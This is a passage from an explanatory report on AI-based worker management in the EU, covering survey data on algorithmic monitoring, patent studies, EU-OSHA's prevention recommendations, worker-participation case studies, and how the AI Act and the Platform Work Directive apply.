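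Most of these figures have fallen slightly or remained stable since 2022. Automatic allocation fell from 30% to 27%, and technology that determines the pace of work from 52% to 48%. Belli and De Keulenaer suggest that the decline in pace and workload reflects a return to normal after the pandemic, but they advise caution because the wording changed. The 2022 question referred to digital "devices", with examples such as tablets and sensors. Some of the national changes are hard to believe. In Iceland, the reported figure for automatic allocation fell from 30% to 12% in three years. Sampling error would not explain such a large drop, and employers are unlikely to have abandoned the technology on that scale.

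The 2025 survey also dropped a question on whether digital technologies increase surveillance at work, though it still measures how many workers report being monitored.

### Why the figures on monitoring differ

Two other recent surveys help put the 25% in context. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, surveyed over 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*, about a quarter of them were affected by algorithmic management, in which digital systems automatically allocate tasks or assess performance. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, asked about three forms of algorithmic management in its 2024 working conditions survey. Its *A new world of work* describes them as "not that widespread".

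| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESENER-3, 2019 | One person per workplace | Machines, systems or computers monitor workers' performance | 8% |
| Eurofound, 2024 | Workers | A computer programme monitors their work performance | 17% |
| OSH Pulse, 2025 | Workers | Digital technologies supervise or monitor their work and behaviour | 25% |
| Joint Research Centre, 2024–2025 | Workers | Their working hours are tracked | 37% |

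The three worker surveys took place at almost the same time, so these figures should not be read as a rise from 8% to 37% in six years. The share goes up as the description gets broader, and tracking working hours may involve only an electronic time clock.

The broader wording and the change of respondent probably explain more of the difference between the surveys than counting workers instead of workplaces does. Someone whose manager checks when they log in might report monitoring, while the person responsible for safety might not think of the login system. Counting workplaces, as ESENER does, would make a technology look rarer if only large employers used it, because they make up a small share of workplaces but employ many people. But in OSH Pulse, workers in the smallest workplaces reported monitoring nearly as often (23%) as those in workplaces with at least 250 employees (26%).

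OSH Pulse and the Joint Research Centre both found that about a quarter of EU workers report algorithmic management. This is the best available estimate of how many people believe that software allocates, directs or assesses their work. It does not measure how many of those systems use AI, which most workers have no way of knowing.

### Patents

Researchers can use patents to study AIWM without relying on what employers or workers know about it. In *Worker management through AI*, the discussion paper that EU-OSHA published in March 2024, the economists Maria Enrica Virgillito and Jacopo Staccioli used patent data and the content of the patents to identify AIWM technologies and map which sectors they reach, according to a news release distributed by Publicnow (2024). They propose this as a basis for measuring how AIWM affects workers, tasks and functions, and conclude that AIWM can harm workers'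 safety and health.

Patents give more detail than ESENER. A patent has to describe how an invention works, while a safety manager who ticks "monitoring workers' performance" in the survey could mean almost any kind of monitoring. A patent for a warehouse system might specify that the system times each movement, compares the result with a target and alerts a supervisor. This detail can show that a developer had close control of workers in mind, even before the product reaches a workplace.

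A patent does not show that anyone uses the invention. A company can patent a wristband that steers a worker's hand and never build it, perhaps because it costs too much or because the company only wants to stop competitors from making one. An employer can also assemble a strict monitoring system from ordinary software that nobody has patented. Patent counts by sector therefore show where inventors see a possible use, which may differ from where workers encounter the technology.

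Patents also contain no data on the health of people who work under these systems. The conclusion about harm therefore rests on what the technologies are designed to do and on other evidence that such control is bad for workers. That is a reasonable basis for deciding which systems to examine first, but not for estimating how many people they have harmed.

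## The prevention proposals and how the reports were received

The 2022 reports recommend dealing with the risks of AIWM before a system reaches the workplace and checking the system for as long as it is in use. Reinhold and colleagues advise precaution because the technology is too new for anyone to predict all its risks. This means guarding against plausible harms, such as strain from a faster pace of work, without waiting for proof that a particular system causes them.

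### The measures

The reports' main proposal is prevention through design, which means removing risks while designing a system. Developers should assess the risks at this stage, and employers should assess them again when they introduce the system. Both should also consider the system's original purpose, since a system meant only to raise productivity may create unintended risks.

Most of the experts interviewed considered worker participation central to prevention. It should start when a system is designed, continue through its evaluation, and cover matters such as tracking, privacy and how workers can get an explanation of a decision. Workers would need training for this, including in how to challenge a system's decisions. Some interviewees wanted safety training to be compulsory for workers and for companies that use AI.

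Several interviewees also wanted an EU-level ethical framework for AI at work. One suggested that it should let workers negotiate how employers collect, store and sell their data, and settle who is responsible when a system harms someone.

EU-OSHA's brief on prevention condenses all this into nine recommendations:

1. Design and run AIWM systems around people, with humans in command at all times.
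2. Tailor risk assessment to AIWM, involve specialists in programming algorithms, and repeat it periodically.
3. Raise awareness and train managers, workers, unions, developers and others.
4. Develop an EU-level ethical framework.
5. Do more interdisciplinary research on AIWM and health.
6. Study how far humans really stay in command.
7. Study whether existing business management models can handle the risks.
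8. Get developers to share more information with researchers.
9. Keep studying systems after their introduction, because they can change.

The last five proposals are about research and information, which reflects how little evidence there was. The brief also reports that many experts considered ethical frameworks insufficient unless employers also comply with existing law.

### A warehouse system from design to review

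To see what these measures would involve, suppose the employer in the imaginary warehouse from earlier wants a system that learns from past orders how long a pick should take and warns anyone who falls behind.

If the developer trains the model only to increase orders per hour, every shorter pick will count as an improvement. A risk assessment at the design stage might lead the developer to allow extra time for heavy items and high shelves, and to set a minimum time that the model can't go below.

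Before buying the system, the employer would consult the pickers. The two sides might agree that it records averages for each aisle instead of individual pauses, and that supervisors won't use it for discipline. The employer would then do its own risk assessment, since the developer doesn't know how crowded the aisles are or how old the staff are. Pickers would learn what data the system collects and how to contest a target, and a supervisor would be able to suspend the system.

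Periodic review matters because the system keeps learning. Suppose the target starts at 14 seconds per item, and pickers who hurry to beat it lower the model's estimate by 2% a month. Each change is less than a third of a second, so hardly anyone notices. After six months the target is 14 × 0.98⁶, or about 12.4 seconds, and the expected pace has risen from 257 items an hour to 290. Nobody decided on this 13% increase, and the original risk assessment covered the slower pace. A minimum time per item set at the design stage would have prevented the increase, but only if someone had foreseen the problem.

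The proposals are less helpful when safety and productivity conflict. The "human in command" principle protects a warehouse picker only if the supervisor, who may also have targets to meet, is willing to suspend the picker's target.

### How much evidence there is that the measures work

Reinhold and colleagues give one example of a specific limit. An interviewee described an organisation where employees and employer agreed that workers would wear Google smart glasses for only six hours at a time, to reduce eye fatigue. Others could copy this measure, but six hours is most of a shift, and the report gives no evidence that the limit reduced fatigue.

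The other measures also rest on interviews and literature, not on trials that compared workplaces with and without them. Interviewees said that managers seldom consulted staff before introducing AI-based systems and at best usually informed them once the systems were in place. Reinhold and colleagues report that experts therefore wanted regulation to guarantee worker participation.

Some more direct evidence has since appeared. EU-OSHA's *Healthy Workplaces Summit*, a summary of a December 2025 conference, describes a comparison of two car-industry companies that used AIWM to allocate tasks and monitor performance. The Italian company had carried out an extensive risk assessment with safety specialists and workers. Its operators reported less stress and more control, though the researchers raised the possibility that they would lose some cognitive skills. The Belgian company had put productivity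 first, and the researchers found intense work, little autonomy and high staff turnover. These results are consistent with the proposals, but the Belgian company was a large manufacturer and the Italian one a smaller supplier, so participation is only one of several possible explanations.

At the same conference, Elsbeth de Korte of the Dutch research organisation TNO reported that strong participation, transparency and practices that increase autonomy can halve the negative effect of algorithmic management on stress and workload. Her project used data from the 2022 OSH Pulse survey, which cannot establish that participation caused the reduction. An OECD experiment in three German firms is potentially stronger evidence. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that consultation with workers in the experiment improved job quality while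 preserving productivity gains.

### The 2024 report on worker participation

EU-OSHA commissioned a separate report on worker participation, the measure that the experts valued most. In *Worker participation and representation*, Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024) examined how workers' representatives can prevent psychosocial risks from AIWM and what obstacles they face. Their search of seven leading journals found only 12 relevant papers, half of them from a single journal, so they added reports from international organisations and research centres. They also compiled case studies from documents and, in one case, an interview with a researcher.

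They identify three obstacles. Workers may not notice a system built into ordinary work processes, and even representatives who know about it may be unable to find out how it makes decisions. Representatives also need enough power to make the employer negotiate, which they often lack in small firms and on delivery platforms.

In some of the case studies, workers or their unions had a say in how a system was used. After 22 workers were trapped underground in 2013, a Swedish mining company installed a system that tracks everyone's position. The unions accepted it on condition that the data stayed anonymous except in emergencies, so that managers could not use it to time breaks or measure individual productivity. At a Danish manufacturer, volunteers tested smartwatches that allocate tasks and reported back to management and the safety representatives. The company then extended the watches only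 to workers who wanted them.

At two delivery cooperatives in Spain, a member assigns orders with the help of open-source software, riders can decline an order without penalty, and nobody cycles for more than three hours a day. Both cooperatives are small, and one had only seven workers. Their riders largely share control of the business, so their practices are weak evidence of what an ordinary employer would agree to.

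National law can strengthen the representatives' position. Since 2021, German works councils have been able to call in an expert at the company's expense when it introduces AI. A Spanish law from the same year requires employers to inform workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions, though it does not require them to hand over the source code. Molina and colleagues conclude that such rights are not enough without technical knowledge, and that involving workers from the earliest stages works best.

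The cases show only that representatives can change what a system records and who has to use it. Those are worthwhile results, but the report includes no health measurements from before and after these changes. Molina and colleagues also chose the cases from earlier research and in discussion with EU-OSHA, and most come from places with strong unions or worker ownership, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

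### The legal gaps and the law in late 2026

The 2022 overview by Christenko and colleagues found that EU law already covered much of AI-based worker management (AIWM), but not very precisely. The 1989 OSH Framework Directive requires employers to assess risks and consult workers, but does not mention AI. Consent is valid under data protection law only if people give it freely, which workers afraid of losing their jobs rarely can. The AI Act, then a proposal, required human oversight only for "high-risk" systems.

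The AI Act and a directive on platform work have since become law. The table shows what each of the main EU laws offers a warehouse picker.

| Law | What it provides | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| OSH Framework Directive (1989) | A duty on employers to assess all risks and consult workers, including about new technology | Has no specific rules on AI or algorithms |
| General Data Protection Regulation (2016) | Rights over personal data and safeguards against some automated decisions | Does not stop an employer from setting an exhausting target |
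| AI Act (2024) | Human oversight and transparency for high-risk systems | Does not cover software outside its definition of AI |
| Platform Work Directive (2024) | Information about automated systems, human review and a right to contest decisions | Applies only to platform work |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that allocate tasks or monitor and evaluate workers' performance. It probably covers the warehouse system that learns how long picking an item should take, but not software that only enforces a 15-second limit a manager typed in.

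The Act gives the task of establishing risk management systems mainly to the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, although Molina and colleagues write that employers who use such systems must do this. Employers have to assign people to oversee a high-risk system and inform workers and their representatives before using it.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Most obligations for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment, so the August 2026 date may no longer apply to employers.

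Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission used the deadline to urge them to do so quickly and fully. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) also called on governments to act urgently. A delivery rider's rights in practice will depend on how each country carries out the directive.

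### The 2026 paper on AI for safety

EU-OSHA's discussion paper of April 2026 covers how the AI Act applies to AI meant to protect workers, such as wearables, robots and exoskeletons. According to The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety*, the university's researchers based the paper on a literature review. They argue that the Act permits AI for safety purposes but strictly limits or bans systems that recognise emotions or monitor employees intensively. The difference between permitted and restricted uses is often very small.

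The EU's AI Act now bans AI that recognises emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This affects some of the benefits claimed in the 2022 reports, such as detecting stress from body language or speech. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the ban, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) points out, so the reports could hardly have allowed for it.

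The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects when a forklift driver is tired, but it does cover one that infers from the driver's face that he is anxious, unless the employer can rely on an exception. Stefania Marassi, one of the researchers, told the 2025 conference that the exceptions are narrow and that the ban has significant implications for some stress-monitoring tools.

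EU-OSHA stresses that complying with the AI Act does not by itself make a system lawful, because other EU and national laws still apply. The paper ends with open questions, so it is more useful for identifying legal uncertainties than for resolving them.

### The campaign and the response

EU-OSHA promoted its findings through its 2023–2025 Healthy Workplaces Campaign, "Safe and healthy work in the digital age", which had AIWM as one of five priority areas. EU-OSHA counts more than 900 events and around 40,000 participants, but these figures don't measure whether employers changed anything. At the closing conference, two of the campaign's award winners presented their projects, a robot that unloads whiskey casks and a self-steering system for vineyard tractors. Neither project is mainly about managing workers, though both may well prevent injuries.

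Austria's labour inspectorate developed a "Digitalisation Risk Matrix" that combines the campaign's priority areas with types of psychosocial risk, to help workplaces assess those risks. This shows that a national safety body has adopted the agency's framework, but not that the tool improves health. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Workplace Safety and Health* (2025), from the Federation of European Ergonomics Societies, also explains AIWM to the federation's readers. This helps spread the ideas, but the federation is a campaign partner, not an independent reviewer.

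EU politicians have been supportive too. At the conference, Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, called EU-OSHA a strategic partner and asked for legislation on algorithmic management. Later that month, Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose some. In March 2026 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, adopted an opinion on the subject. EESC (2026) describes the opinion as a roadmap for strengthening workers' rights and job quality.

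The Commission has been consulting on a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it. The planned chapter fits EU-OSHA's concerns, but this does not show that the reports caused it. Unions and legal scholars were asking for similar rules, and experience with delivery platforms had already led to a directive.

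The Swedish review of platform work used EU-OSHA's work as a starting point, and Müller and colleagues analysed the agency's survey data. Neither use amounts to an endorsement of the nine recommendations.

The most relevant objection to prevention through design comes from a 2023 paper cited by Molina and colleagues. In it, Aude Cefaliello, of the European Trade Union Institute, and colleagues argue that "safety by design" is not enough and that new regulations must also cover risks that arise once a system is in use. Molina and colleagues present this as a criticism of regulation, not of the 2022 reports, which recommend repeated assessment after a system is introduced. The disagreement is more about whether a recommendation is enough. Cefaliello had raised the legal issue before the reports appeared, in *The Interconnection between the AI Act and the EU's Occupational Safety* (2022), where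 she and Kullmann asked what the AI Act's promised "consistency" with existing EU law would mean.

### Whether new binding rules are needed

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing laws leave gaps. An employer can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, and the platform directive does not help people in conventional jobs. They want all employers to assess the risks of AI systems before and during use, guarantee independent human review and suspend harmful systems. They also want unions to bargain over how systems are designed and introduced, because workers have no real influence if they only hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

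The European Trade Union Confederation also favours binding rules. At the 2025 conference, its confederal secretary, Giulio Romani, called for a general directive on psychosocial risks, which would cover stress from algorithms. In Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Susanna Salovaara, who heads the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the coming rules.

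Employers can reasonably argue that existing law is enough and that governments should enforce it. The Framework Directive already obliges employers to assess every risk and to consult workers about new technology, whether or not it uses AI. A law about algorithms could duplicate these duties, add paperwork for small firms and become outdated as the technology changes. At the conference, Kris De Meester of the employers' group BusinessEurope was more conciliatory. He said that employers had no single view on psychosocial risks but agreed that these risks were a priority, and he emphasised trust and dialogue.

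Both sides can use the finding that risk assessments covered digital technology in fewer than half of EU workplaces in 2024. The low figure may mean that authorities don't enforce the general duty, or that the duty is too vague for employers to know what it requires. The warehouse case suggests that vagueness is at least part of the problem. The employer must already deal with the strain of a faster pace, but nothing in the Framework Directive specifically requires a record of how the target changed from 14 seconds to 12.4. Without that record, an inspector would struggle to show that the system had sped up the work.
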